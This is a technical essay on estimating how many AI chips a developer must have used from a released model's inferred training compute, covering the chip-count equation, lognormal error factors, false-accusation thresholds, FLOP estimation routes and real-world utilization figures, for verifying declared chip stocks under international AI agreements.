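# From inferred training FLOP to a chip-count interval: uncertainty, decision thresholds and false accusations

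## What is compared with what

To estimate a developer's chip count, a verifier, usually a foreign government or an inspectorate, examines a released AI model, estimates how much computation its training took, and works out how many chips the developer must have had running to finish in the time available. The verifier then compares the result with the number of chips that the developer, or its government, says it holds. If the estimate is far higher than the declared number, either the estimate or the declaration is wrong.

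Several proposals for international agreements on AI begin with an inventory of chips, because chips are expensive, specialized physical objects made in few places. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, estimate that fewer than twenty plants fabricate the most advanced ones. But an owner can leave chips off the inventory, and a released model is one of the few pieces of evidence about the missing chips that does not come from the inventory. This evidence is rough because outsiders rarely know how long the training lasted or how efficiently the chips worked, so an honest verifier ends up with a range of possible chip counts. The difficulty is deciding when that range rules out the declared number.

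### From operations to chips

Training a model means repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers, often many billions of them, until its outputs fit the training data. Training is done through additions and multiplications, which are counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single arithmetic step on numbers that can have a fractional part. Training compute is the total number of these operations over the whole run. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) puts the most powerful systems of that year at roughly 1e25 FLOP (a 1 followed by 25 zeros). A verifier without access to the developer's records has to estimate the total from the model, and this estimate is the inferred training FLOP, F.

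Every AI chip has a rated peak, the number of operations per second that its maker claims for it under ideal conditions. The peak depends on the number format, meaning how many bits the chip spends on each number. Fewer bits give coarser numbers but faster arithmetic, and halving the bits roughly doubles the peak on chips that support both formats. A chip of the class of Nvidia's H100, a standard data-center processor, has a peak of 9.89e14 FLOP per second in BF16, a 16-bit format common in training. (That is the "dense" rating, which leaves out a faster mode that skips zeros.)

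Real training runs fall well short of the chips' rated peak because chips wait for data, for one another, and for engineers to restart them after a crash. Utilization is the share of the rated peak, at a stated number format, that a run turns into useful model computation. A chip's sustained throughput is its peak multiplied by the utilization. The run length, T, is the calendar time during which the chips worked on the run. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) write in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that frontier development typically takes multiple months.

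The required chip count, N, is then the total work divided by the work that one chip gets through:

N = F / (rated peak × utilization × T)

In an invented example, a verifier infers F = 1e26 FLOP from a released model, and its best guesses are a utilization of 0.39 and a run length of 95 days. The developer has a declared stock, S, of 8,000 H100-class chips. One chip sustains 9.89e14 × 0.39, or about 3.86e14 FLOP per second, and so completes about 3.17e21 FLOP over the run's 8.2 million seconds. Dividing 1e26 by this gives a central estimate of about 32,000 for N, the number of chips required. The mismatch ratio R, which is this estimate divided by S, is about four.

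To complete the training run, 8,000 chips would have needed 375 days at 39% utilization, or 146 days at 100%, which nobody achieves. Alternatively, the run may have lasted 95 days and used only 2.5e25 FLOP, a quarter of the estimate. Each of these explanations seems unlikely on its own. But a somewhat longer run, good utilization and an inflated compute estimate could together account for the factor of four, which is much easier to believe than any one of them accounting for all of it.

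Earlier work on AI verification uses the same division, with different choices for the unknowns. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, puts the minimum number of chips for a run of H FLOP at H/(aT), where a is the number of operations one chip can do in a day and T is the length of the run in days. The formula assumes every chip works at its peak rate. For a projected run of 1.27e26 FLOP, it gives at least 1.47 million H100-days, or about 4,030 chips working for a year. At a utilization of 0.39, the same run would occupy a little over 10,000 chips for the year.

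Baker and colleagues use the version that includes utilization, but their verifier starts from a known data center instead of a released model. It meters the chips to find how many chip-hours the operator used, then checks whether the declared training runs account for them. Baker and colleagues advise a high guess at utilization, so that an unusually efficient operator cannot fit in secret work. This is strict, because the declared work then accounts for fewer chip-hours, and an honest operator with mediocre engineering may be left with hours it cannot explain. When the verifier starts from a released model, the same high guess is lenient, because it lowers the estimate of how many chips the model needed. A "conservative" utilization figure from one problem therefore cannot be reused in the other without checking whether it protects the verifier or the operator.

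### Why only an excess counts

If the inferred training FLOP had been 1e25 and the required count about 3,200 chips, the verifier would have learned nothing about whether the declaration of 8,000 was true. A developer with 8,000 chips could have trained that model, and so could a developer with 80,000 that used a small fraction of them. Baker and colleagues make the related point that inspecting public AI products misses whatever a developer keeps unpublished. The required count is at best a lower bound on the chips that somebody had, so it gives the verifier reason to question the declaration only if it is credibly above the declared stock.

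Even then there may be an innocent explanation, such as chips the developer rented from a company in another country. The comparison tests whether the declared chips could have trained the model, and a truthful inventory can fail it.

The comparison assumes throughout that all the declared chips were available for the whole run. Hardly any developers work this way, because they also need chips to serve customers and run experiments. If only half of the 8,000 chips had been free, the gap in the example would be a factor of eight. The assumption gives the declarer the benefit of the doubt, which seems the right default when the alternative is to guess at a company's internal schedule.

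The other assumption is that the declared stock is already expressed in one reference chip type. Actual stocks are mixed and must be converted, generally by comparing rated peak performance. Using 8-bit integer operations, Baker and colleagues equate 100 high-end gaming cards with 33 H100s. But chips with the same rated peak can perform very differently in training. Shavit distinguishes gaming cards from data-center chips because the links between gaming cards carry less data, and a large training run depends on those links. Converting by peak alone therefore tends to overstate what a stock of poorly connected chips could do, which also favors the declarer.

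### Ranges, factors and the lognormal

The run in the example lasted 95 days, but the verifier can only estimate that it probably lasted between 60 and 150. This range is a 90% interval, meaning the verifier puts a 90% chance on the true length falling inside it, 5% on a shorter run and 5% on a longer one. If a well-calibrated verifier gave this range for a hundred different runs, about five would turn out to be shorter than 60 days and about five longer than 150.

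The error in quantities like these is usually easier to state as a factor than as a plus-or-minus. "Within 3×" means that the 90% interval runs from the estimate divided by three to the estimate multiplied by three. If F is estimated at 1e26 within 3×, the interval is 3.3e25 to 3e26. The error factor of three is only an example, and the actual uncertainty in FLOP estimates has to be determined empirically.

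Error factors go with a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the quantity follows a bell curve. The true value is therefore as likely to be more than double the median as less than half of it. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives an estimate with nearly this shape for the number of AI chips smuggled to China through 2025. In H100-equivalents, the median is 660,000 and the 90% interval runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The lower end is the median divided by about 2.3, and the upper end is the median multiplied by about 2.4. A symmetrical bell curve with the same median and upper end would have a lower end of minus 280,000 chips.

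The log-standard deviation σ measures the spread of a lognormal. It is the standard deviation of the quantity's natural logarithm. Since 90% of a bell curve lies within 1.645 standard deviations of its center, σ equals ln(error factor) / 1.645. An error factor of 2 gives 0.693 / 1.645, or 0.42. The conversion is useful because the chip-count equation only multiplies and divides, and logarithms turn those operations into addition and subtraction.

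### Two ways to be wrong

The exclusion threshold is the value of R above which the verifier says that the declared stock cannot explain the model. The verifier would accuse the developer in the example with a threshold of three, but not with a threshold of five.

Suppose this developer told the truth and has only 8,000 chips. Its training run took 4e25 FLOP and lasted 117 days at a utilization of 0.5. These figures are consistent with each other, and the utilization and run length both lie within the verifier's 90% ranges. But the verifier inferred a training compute 2.5 times too high and used its middle guesses for everything else, so it arrives at 32,000 chips. The false-accusation rate is the probability that a truthful declarer's model exceeds the threshold.

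The verifier can also make the opposite mistake and miss a real understatement. For example, a developer holds 32,000 chips, declares 8,000, and trains a model with 1e26 FLOP, but the verifier infers only 4e25. The required count is then about 12,600 chips and R is 1.6, which most verifiers would let pass. The detection probability is the probability of catching a declarer who understated its stock by a given ratio.

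Raising the threshold reduces false accusations but lets more false declarations through. Only a better estimate reduces both errors at once. How much this matters depends on the likely size of the lies, which may be small. By Epoch AI's median estimate, smuggled chips would make up roughly a third of China's total compute. A state in that position that declared everything except the smuggled chips would understate its stock by a factor of only about 1.5, compared with four in the invented example.

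### Proposals that rest on declared stocks

No verification regime now in force uses this kind of comparison. It would fit naturally in one of the proposed agreements under which states or companies declare their chips, where it could be used to check whether a declaration is complete.

Shavit's scheme shows why a complete list of chips matters. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training, and inspectors would check a random sample of chips for snapshots from forbidden runs. To catch the projected run of 1.27e26 FLOP with 90% probability, inspectors would have to sample about 60 chips a year from an owner of 100,000, and about 6,000 a year from an owner of 10 million. They therefore need to know how many chips an owner has to set the sample size. They also can't sample chips that are missing from the list. An owner with 8,000 declared chips and 24,000 hidden ones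 could train on the hidden ones and pass even if inspectors examined every declared chip. To prevent this, Shavit proposes tracking chips from the factory onward.

Scher and Thiergart propose that countries report their data centers, count the chips in them and keep a registry, and that inspectors check that a random sample of the listed chips is present. They concede that this would be hard to start, since millions of relevant chips already exist and, to their knowledge, nobody has tracked them centrally. Wasil and colleagues review ten verification methods, one of which closely resembles the chip-count comparison but uses customs records in place of a model. Under that method, a violation would be suspected if a region imported far more chips than its declared facilities are known to need.

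In Baker and colleagues' framework, organizations declare both what they own and what they use it for. To verify a simple cap on ownership, however, the verifier needs only the ownership declaration and some assurance that no large undeclared clusters exist. A chip count inferred from a released model would probably be most directly useful for providing that assurance, which newer work still leaves open. For example, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) treats the effectiveness of chip monitoring as dependent on how much of the total stock it covers, but leaves the extent of that coverage to other research. Outside any treaty, analysts have begun to count chips from both supply and demand. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds up the chips that China has procured, and a companion piece reasons back from what the country's models need.

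Numerical error rates are scarce in this literature. Wasil and colleagues list imperfect detection as a limitation and hope that overlapping methods will compensate for one another's gaps. Scher and Thiergart set a numerical target for deterrence: verification and enforcement should make violations many times harder, for instance by making a prohibited run take more than a hundred times as long. Baker and colleagues assess each mechanism for false alarms, among other properties, and discuss qualitatively how honest operators might trigger them. Shavit gives the clearest figure, a 90% detection probability for chip sampling. That figure does not measure how often the same procedure would falsely accuse honest operators, though this may well be rare, because a snapshot from a forbidden run is direct evidence of that run. A chip count inferred from a released model provides no such direct evidence.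 Its false accusations result from the width of the interval, and the estimate of F may contribute most to that width.

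## Expressing the inferred FLOP as a distribution

F enters the chip-count equation as a median and a spread. The running example fixes the median at 1e26 FLOP, but the spread depends on how the verifier estimated F. A verifier with only the finished model can estimate F in three ways: by counting the operations, by working back from the model's loss (a measure of how badly it predicts text), or by comparing the model's test scores with those of models whose compute is public.

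A fourth method calculates training FLOP from the hardware a developer has disclosed. Epoch AI's *Estimation* describes how the research organization uses it to fill gaps in its database of AI models, by multiplying the chip-days by the chip's rated peak and the utilization. For example, ImageGPT's developer reported roughly 2,500 days of work on Nvidia V100 chips, which comes to 8.1e21 FLOP at a utilization of 0.3. The method reverses the chip-count equation, so a verifier can't use it to check the developer's figures independently.

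### Counting the operations

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To process one token it uses each of its parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOP. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how to change each parameter and costs twice as much again. The total is 6 FLOP per parameter per token:

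F ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens processed during training, including repeats. For DeepMind's Chinchilla model, which has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives 5.9e23 FLOP.

The coefficient of 6 is a good approximation. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, counted the operations layer by layer for six models and got between 0.99 and 1.10 times the shortcut's result. *Hugging Carbon* (2026), a study of the emissions from training, puts the coefficient typically between 5 and 8. If the verifier treats that as a 90% range, it contributes a σ of about 0.14, which is very small compared with the uncertainties that follow.

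A verifier with the weights can also count P directly. In a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, P must be the number of active parameters, those that a given token passes through. If the developer keeps the weights secret, P becomes uncertain too. *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) estimates size from how well a model continues famous books, because larger models memorize more of them. The estimates track true size closely on 19 open models that don't use mixture-of-experts (R² = 0.95), and for closed models the method gives lower bounds. But memorization depends on total parameters, so for a mixture-of-experts model the method doesn't give the active count needed to calculate F.

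Almost all the error is therefore in D. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, lists three 8-billion-parameter models trained on 1, 15 and 36 trillion tokens. Their training compute ranges from 4.8e22 to 1.7e24 FLOP, although they are the same size. A verifier who knew only the size and took 1 to 36 trillion tokens as a 90% interval would have a median of 6 trillion tokens and an error factor of 6, or a σ of 1.09.

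Theory doesn't narrow the range of plausible token counts much. Hoffmann and colleagues found that a fixed compute budget gives the lowest loss at around 20 tokens per parameter. That would be 160 billion tokens for an 8-billion-parameter model, but Qwen3-8B was trained on 36 trillion, 225 times as many. Developers who expect heavy use of a model have good reason to ignore the rule, since a small model trained for longer is cheaper to run.

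If the developer publishes its token count and the verifier believes it, the error nearly vanishes. But a developer that has understated its chips also has a motive to understate its tokens, and can easily do so. Honest figures also have gaps. *Limite 1B* (2026), the technical report on a small language model, compares that model's compute with its rivals' and calls its own 6PD figures "an estimate, not a measured total". For one rival family, Qwen3.5, it has to assume that the token count is the 36 trillion reported for the previous generation.

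### Can the weights reveal the token count?

Reading D off the weights would solve most of the verifier's problem, but no published method appears to do this with a tested error. The closest is *Dataset Size Recovery from LoRA Weights* (2024), which trains a classifier to predict how many images were used to fine-tune an image generator. The classifier's input is the spectrum of each weight matrix in a small add-on set (the strengths of the separate patterns that make up the matrix). Fine-tuning is a short extra round of training on a finished model, so this result is weak evidence about pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text from trillions of tokens.

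Newer work estimates the composition of the training data, not its size. *WARP* (2026) estimates the shares of different subjects in the training mixture, with an average error of 0.046 on BERT and 0.104 on GPT-2-Small, both small models by current standards. *Can Released LLM Vocabularies Support Token-Level Estimation of Hidden Corpora?* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) uses a model's released token list and gets relative errors as low as 3%. These are good results, but shares don't determine the size of a corpus, since one that is 60% web pages could contain 1 trillion tokens or 36 trillion. *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (2025) finds substitutes for a model's fine-tuning data, but says it is unknown how much information about training data the weights contain.

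Some properties of the weights do change during training, so they might help estimate the token count. *Diffract* (2026) finds that the overall size of the weight matrices peaks at around 100 billion tokens, so a single reading can correspond to two token counts. Frontier models are all far past that peak, and the decline beyond it may be regular enough to use. *A Two-Parameter Weibull Framework for Diagnosing Transformer Weight Distributions* (2026) tracks the shape of the weight distribution through training, and covers open models trained on 300 billion to 18 trillion tokens. Somebody could build an estimator from signals like these and measure its error on a few held-out models with published token counts. Until somebody does, a verifier has no basis for choosing a σ for this method and shouldn't use it in an accusation.

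### Working back from the loss

A model's loss L is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lower is better. Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters and 5 to 500 billion tokens, and fitted this formula to the results:

L = E + A/P^α + B/D^β

E is the loss of an ideal predictor, which is above zero because text is never wholly predictable. The second term is the penalty for having a finite number of parameters, and the third is the penalty for finite training. A verifier who knows P and measures L can solve for the remaining unknown:

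D = (B / (L − E − A/P^α))^(1/β)

To see how an error in L carries over, hold P and the constants fixed and differentiate the formula. This gives dL = −β × (B/D^β) × d ln D, and therefore:

d ln D = −dL / (β·B/D^β)

The denominator is β times the part of the loss that more data could still remove. In a heavily trained model that part is tiny, so a small error in the loss produces a large relative error in D. F is proportional to D, so the same relative error carries over to F.

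For a model with P = 4e11 and D = 1.5e13, F is 3.6e25 FLOP. With Hoffmann and colleagues' published constants (B = 410.7, β = 0.28), the data term is 0.084, and multiplying it by β gives 0.0235. A loss error of 0.01 then shifts ln D by 0.43, which changes D by a factor of about 1.5 and would still be a good level of accuracy.

The result depends on the constants. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the data points from a published plot and refitted the formula. They found that the original optimizer had stopped too early and that the original paper had rounded the exponents too coarsely. The new fit has a larger β, so the data term shrinks faster and is smaller at 15 trillion tokens.

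| Constants | B/D^β at 15 trillion tokens | Shift in D from a loss error of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, as published (β = 0.28) | 0.084 | 1.5× |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, unrounded (β = 0.2849) | 0.072 | 1.6× |
| Besiroglu and colleagues (β = 0.3658) | 0.032 | 2.4× |
| Besiroglu and colleagues, keeping five outlying runs (β = 0.452) | 0.014 | 4.9× |

The derivative is accurate only for small errors, and 0.01 is not small compared with a data term of 0.032. Solving the formula exactly with the main refit shows that a reading 0.01 too high makes D too small by a factor of 2.1, while a reading 0.01 too low makes it too large by a factor of 2.8. The error is therefore larger in the direction that hurts the declarer. A reading 0.032 too low has no solution, because no amount of data could produce such a loss.

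An error of 0.01 in the loss is within the range reported for small models when training runs differ only in their random starting point or the order of the data. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) reports a standard deviation of about 0.0027 over five such runs of a 50-million-parameter model, and *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports about 0.008 for a 300-million-parameter model trained on very little data. Under the main refit, these standard deviations correspond to a σ in D of 0.23 and 0.69. *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining* (2026) finds average gaps in training loss of 0.011 and 0.016 between pairs of runs, measured over the course of training. All these models are tiny compared with frontier models, where the noise may well be smaller.

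The choice of constants causes much larger errors. If the model above follows the refit exactly, its loss is 1.893, and a verifier using the original published constants would infer 1.6 trillion tokens, about a ninth of the true 15 trillion. If the model instead follows the original constants, its loss is 1.820, and a verifier using the refit could not infer any token count, because under the refit no model of that size can get below 1.862 even with unlimited text. The two fits describe largely the same experiments, but they diverge here because this model has 25 times the parameters and 30 times the tokens of the largest ones in the data.

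Better fitting may not fix this. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) searched four sets of scaling experiments for other constants that matched the data at least as well as those the standard procedure returns. When they extrapolated to 300 times the largest training compute, the compute estimates for the same target loss differed by factors of between 14 and 146. Part of that spread comes from the standard procedure stopping short of the best fit, and they tied D to 20 tokens per parameter, whereas a verifier knows P separately. But they built an artificial example in which two fits, both within 1% of the best possible one, still differed 74.6-fold. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) likewise finds that the formula's predictions get worse as the gap in compute widens.

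*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) correctly concludes that the formula's main lesson, how to divide compute between parameters and data, survives a range of perturbations. Developers mostly need that guidance, but the verifier needs the absolute level of the loss, which is much more fragile.

The constants are also specific to one dataset and one tokenizer. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fitted new constants to apply the formula to C4, a web dataset, and with these a loss error of 0.01 shifts D by 2.3×. A verifier would have to train its own series of models on data resembling the developer's, which it has probably never seen. It would also need the developer's model from the end of pretraining, because later training on conversations changes how well a model predicts ordinary text.

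### Imputing compute from benchmark scores

When everything else is secret, Epoch AI falls back on test results. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a score, and models trained with more compute tend to score higher. Epoch AI describes roughly this procedure:

1. Collect scores on many benchmarks for models with known training compute, such as the Llama 3 family.
2. For each benchmark, fit an S-shaped curve of score against compute.
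3. Read the curve backwards, from the unknown model's score to the compute that would typically produce it.
4. Leave out some of the scores and check that the results stay reasonable.
5. Combine the answer with anything else known about the developer's computing resources.

For models from 2024, Epoch AI also restricted the reference group to those with algorithms at least about as efficient as Llama 3's.

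A verifier has to drop the fifth step because the developer's resources are in dispute. An estimate of F that relies on either the declared chip stock or an intelligence estimate of hidden chips will naturally agree with whichever one it used.

Inferring training FLOP, F, from a benchmark score amplifies errors, much as inferring it from the loss does. If the score s, as a fraction of full marks, follows a logistic curve in ln F with steepness k, then a small error ds in the score produces an error d ln F = ds / (k·s·(1 − s)). An error of one percentage point in the score therefore produces about five times as large an error in ln F at a score of 95% as at 50%. Old benchmarks on which every strong model scores near the top are nearly worthless for this purpose, so the verifier has to keep finding harder ones.

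A more serious problem is that the curve gives the compute a typical reference model would have needed, and the developer may have needed less. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu et al., 2024) reports, from over 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023, that the compute required for a given performance halved about every 8 months, with a 95% interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. If the reference models are 16 months behind the developer's methods, then at the central rate the verifier overestimates F by a factor of four, which is the entire mismatch in the running example. The verifier could not then distinguish an honest developer with 8,000 chips and up-to-date methods from one that had lied.

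The verifier can correct for a bias like this by dividing F by four, but must then include the uncertainty in that factor. Over 16 months, the factor ranges from about 2.2 to 9.2, which adds a σ of about 0.36. The halving rate is dated and describes only pretraining. Progress also affects the loss route, because Ho and colleagues measured performance by how well models predicted text.

Training on another model's outputs also inflates the estimate. In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model to imitate a stronger "teacher", and the student can reach scores that would otherwise have taken far more compute. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) describes the best-known dispute, in which OpenAI accused DeepSeek of copying GPT-4o's outputs to train a model that performed comparably at a purported 5% of the cost. Whether or not the accusation is true, a verifier who inferred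 compute from such a student's scores would attribute to the developer operations that ran on the teacher's chips. Training on the benchmark questions themselves inflates F too.

### Reused weights and reinforcement learning

Even a perfectly accurate FLOP count can include work that is irrelevant to estimating a developer's chip count. Developers often start from a base model, a set of existing pretrained weights, and train it further. Epoch AI's database includes the base model's compute in the total. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), which proposes chips that keep verifiable receipts of their work, would likewise trace the operations back to the random numbers from which training began. This total correctly describes how much computation a model embodies, but it is the wrong number to divide among a developer's chips because it includes the earlier training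 of the base model.

F and the run length have to describe the same work. Suppose the model in the running example consists of a downloaded base that took 8e25 FLOP and further training that took 2e25. The verifier's total of 1e26 is correct and implies 32,000 chips over 95 days, but the developer's own share needs only about 6,300 over the same period, which is within the 8,000 it declared. A verifier who has the weights can compare them with those of public base models, though that won't help if another company supplied the base privately. If the developer trained the base itself a year earlier, its own chips did all the work, but not within those 95 days.

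A published count can also omit earlier training stages. The figure in *Limite 1B* for one rival model, MiniCPM5 2B, covers only 1 trillion tokens of a middle stage and none of the pretraining before it. The figure for another, VibeThinker 3B, covers a single training stage. A verifier who copied such figures would underestimate F and let a false declaration pass.

Reinforcement learning is the other common omission. In this later stage, the model attempts tasks, an automatic grader or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Generating a token takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter and training on it takes another 6, but the pretraining total includes none of these tokens. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) treated fine-tuning as small beside pretraining, except for a small robotics model called Swift, whose fine-tuning used about 200% of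 its pretraining compute. That judgment predates the routine use of long reinforcement-learning stages, so it is unreliable for a model from 2026. *Limite 1B* excludes reinforcement learning even from the count for its own model.

If the verifier leaves out reinforcement learning, F is too low, which favors the declarer and is tolerable in a test that only acts on an excess. If the declarer started from somebody else's base weights, F is too high and can produce a false accusation, so the verifier needs to rule out such weights, or subtract the compute used to train them, before making any comparison.

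### Choosing a σ

Epoch AI sorts the entries in its database into three confidence classes, each defined by a 90% interval. The table gives the matching σ for each. (The widest class is one and a half orders of magnitude, or 31.6×, which Epoch AI writes as 31×.)

| Class | 90% interval | σ | Interval around 1e26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | within 3× | 0.67 | 3.3e25 to 3e26 |
| Likely | within 10× | 1.40 | 1e25 to 1e27 |
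| Speculative | within about 31× | 2.10 | 3.2e24 to 3.2e27 |

In the running example, the true F would have to be below 2.5e25 to explain the fourfold mismatch on its own. Under a lognormal distribution, the chance of that is about 2% for a Confident estimate, 16% for a Likely one and 25% for a Speculative one.

Epoch AI calls an estimate Confident when the developer has reported every detail, or when the only assumption is modest, such as utilization within its usual range. An unreported number format can lower the rating to Likely. The entry for GPT-4, which rests on secondhand reports about hardware and training time, is Speculative.

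By that standard, an estimate from counting operations is Confident only if the verifier has a token count it can trust. The arithmetic alone would justify an interval narrower than 3×, but omitted stages add enough uncertainty to require the full width. If the verifier has guessed D from similar models, the σ of 1.09 calculated above is much too wide for Confident, and the estimate is Likely. Loss inversion is Likely at best, because two fits to the same experiments disagree ninefold, and it is Speculative when the verifier has to extrapolate by a factor of hundreds. The noise between runs would be small enough for Confident if it were the only source of error. Benchmark imputation could be Likely with many unsaturated benchmarks and reference models of the same generation, and otherwise it is Speculative. Where distillation is plausible, no symmetrical interval fits, because the error is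 mostly in one direction.

Averaging over several models from one developer tends to cancel the noise between training runs, which is random error. It doesn't remove systematic errors, such as wrong scaling constants, outdated reference models or an undisclosed teacher, because these can affect all of the models. For n models, the variance of the average is σ² = σ_s² + σ_r²/n, where σ_s is the systematic part and σ_r the random part. Suppose a Likely σ of 1.40 has a random part of 0.70 and a systematic part of 1.21. Averaging over ten models reduces σ only to 1.23, so the error factor falls from 10 to about 7.6. Agreement between routes can also mislead, because algorithmic progress inflates both the loss and benchmark estimates.

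Epoch AI made these classes for readers of a database, who mostly compare hundreds of models and lose little if one entry is wrong, whereas an accusation depends on the lower tail of a single estimate, about a developer that may be trying to mislead. Each class describes the least certain of an entry's compute, parameter count and dataset size, so it may not describe the uncertainty in compute. The boundaries are round numbers, staff assign the classes by judgment, and *Estimation* reports no test of how often the true value fell inside. If the 3× interval contained the true value 80% of the time instead of 90%, σ would be 0.86, and the chance that F is below a quarter of the estimate would rise from about 2% to about 5%.

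## Utilization, precision and run length

The inferred FLOP is the numerator of the chip-count equation, and the utilization, number format and run length in the denominator are also uncertain. Higher utilization, a faster format and a longer run all lower the required chip count, which favors the declarer. The end of each range that favors the declarer needs the most careful estimate, because it determines whether the declared stock of chips could have been enough.

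### Utilization in large runs

Engineers usually report utilization as model FLOP utilization (MFU). The running example uses a range of 0.3 to 0.5, which Epoch AI considers typical of large distributed runs. Measurements from 2025 and 2026 support that range for dense models, which use every parameter for every token, but the best-documented mixture-of-experts run falls well below it.

*H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (Patel and Nishball, 2025) reports about 54% utilization in BF16 for Meta's dense model Llama 3 405B, in benchmarks on 576 to 2,304 H100s in Nvidia's own cluster. Meta's actual training run used about 16,000 H100s and reached 41%.

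Cluster size probably explains only part of that gap. In the same benchmarks, BF16 utilization on a smaller Llama model fell by less than one percentage point when the number of chips rose from 64 to about 2,000. Vooturi, Kalamkar and colleagues kept about 90% of the efficiency when they increased the number of Intel processors 32-fold, to 12,288 (*Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models*, 2026). Software seems to matter more. Utilization in a GPT-3 benchmark on 128 H100s rose from 34% to 54% during 2024 through better software alone, and Meta released its model that July, too early to have had all of those improvements.

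Mixture-of-experts models use chips less efficiently because they do little arithmetic relative to the data the chips must move. Nvidia's *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) finds that matrix multiplications take about 70% of the running time for Llama 3 405B but under 50% for DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model. Without careful optimization, sending tokens between chips can take up to 60% of DeepSeek-V3's training time. With Nvidia's optimizations, a benchmark of the same model sustains 1,048 trillion FLOP per second on each GB200 (the generation after the H100), which is 42% of the chip's BF16 peak.

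Nvidia tuned that benchmark to show off its software. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), by the AI company Reflection, describes a real pretraining run on 6,144 GB300s, a later version of the GB200. Beam is a mixture-of-experts model with 501 billion parameters, of which 23.4 billion are active for each token. Utilization was 21% when the run was going smoothly, but only 13.7% and 7.7% in later stages with longer texts.

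| Training | Chips | Design and format | Utilization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 405B, benchmark (Patel and Nishball) | 576 to 2,304 H100s | dense, BF16 | about 54% |
| Llama 3 405B, benchmark (Patel and Nishball) | 576 to 2,304 H100s | dense, FP8 (8-bit) | about 43% of the FP8 peak |
| Llama 3 405B, Meta's run | about 16,000 H100s | dense, BF16 | 41% |
| DeepSeek-V3, Nvidia's benchmark | GB200s | mixture of experts | 42% of the BF16 peak |
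| Beam, Reflection's run | 6,144 GB300s | mixture of experts, mainly BF16 | 21% |

Utilization in everyday training is often lower than any of the dense figures. Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale*, found average utilization of 25% across 608 jobs that an Nvidia research group ran on H100s. A broader review of Nvidia's clusters found about 20%, against the 35 to 50% that they consider healthy. Many of those jobs were small experiments, which are a poor guide to a developer's main run. But nine jobs on 5,888 chips averaged only 14%, while 49 jobs on 1,024 chips averaged 35%. For an older chip, the Nvidia A100, *EngGPT2* (2026) reports 5.7e22 FLOP over about 250,000 A100-hours, or about 20% of the chip's rated peak.

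Some reported utilization figures are wrong. Pedersen and colleagues describe a mixture-of-experts job on 288 chips that appeared to run at 54% utilization, one of the best results in the fleet. The training software had counted about three times too many operations, and the corrected figure was 18%. A verifier that combined the inflated utilization with a correct F would estimate only about a third of the chips actually used. This error would not harm an honest declarer, but it could let a developer declare far fewer chips than it used without being detected.

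None of these runs reached 60%. The highest figure for an H100 is 56%, the average across the runs in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of filtered training data. *Deep Ignorance* also gives 70% for the same runs, by dividing by the fastest matrix multiplication rate anyone achieves in practice (about 80% of the H100's rated peak) instead of the rated peak. A vendor's claim above 60% probably rests on a small benchmark or a different denominator. The verifier shouldn't apply it to a run on thousands of chips unless the vendor shows the number of chips, the number of days and the peak it divided by.

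### Time lost to failures

When thousands of chips work in step, one failure can stop all of them. Developers save the state of training at intervals, and after a crash they restart from the last save and repeat the lost work. An MFU figure usually covers only the time when training was running. The chip-count equation uses calendar time, so its utilization has to include the stoppages.

Reflection reported steady utilization of 21%. After each restart, the chips typically took 34 minutes to reach 90% of full speed, which lowered the average over all executed steps to 18%. The report separately gives a "goodput" of 77%, the share of elapsed time spent on steps Reflection kept. The rest went to 103 recoveries, repeated work and 1.7 days when Reflection used the cluster for something else. Multiplying 18% by 77% gives an average utilization of about 14% over the full 21.9 days.

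The published totals allow a rough check of the headline 21% utilization. With 23.4 billion active parameters and 23.8 trillion tokens, Beam's pretraining took about 3.3e24 FLOP. At their rated peak, 6,144 chips could have done 2.6e25 FLOP in 21.9 days, so utilization was about 13%. A verifier who combined the 21% figure with the full 21.9 days would underestimate the chip count by at least a third.

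Losses on that scale are not inevitable. Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won’t limit AI scaling* models the share of time lost as

L = c/t + gλt/2

Here t is the time between saves, c is the time each save takes, g is the number of chips and λ is the failure rate per chip. The first term is the loss from saving, and the second is the loss from repeating work after failures, which averages half an interval per failure. Saving more often raises the first and lowers the second. Llama 3 405B had 419 failures in 54 days on 16,384 chips, or about one every three hours. With saves of about 2.5 seconds, the best interval is roughly four minutes, and the total loss is 2.1%.

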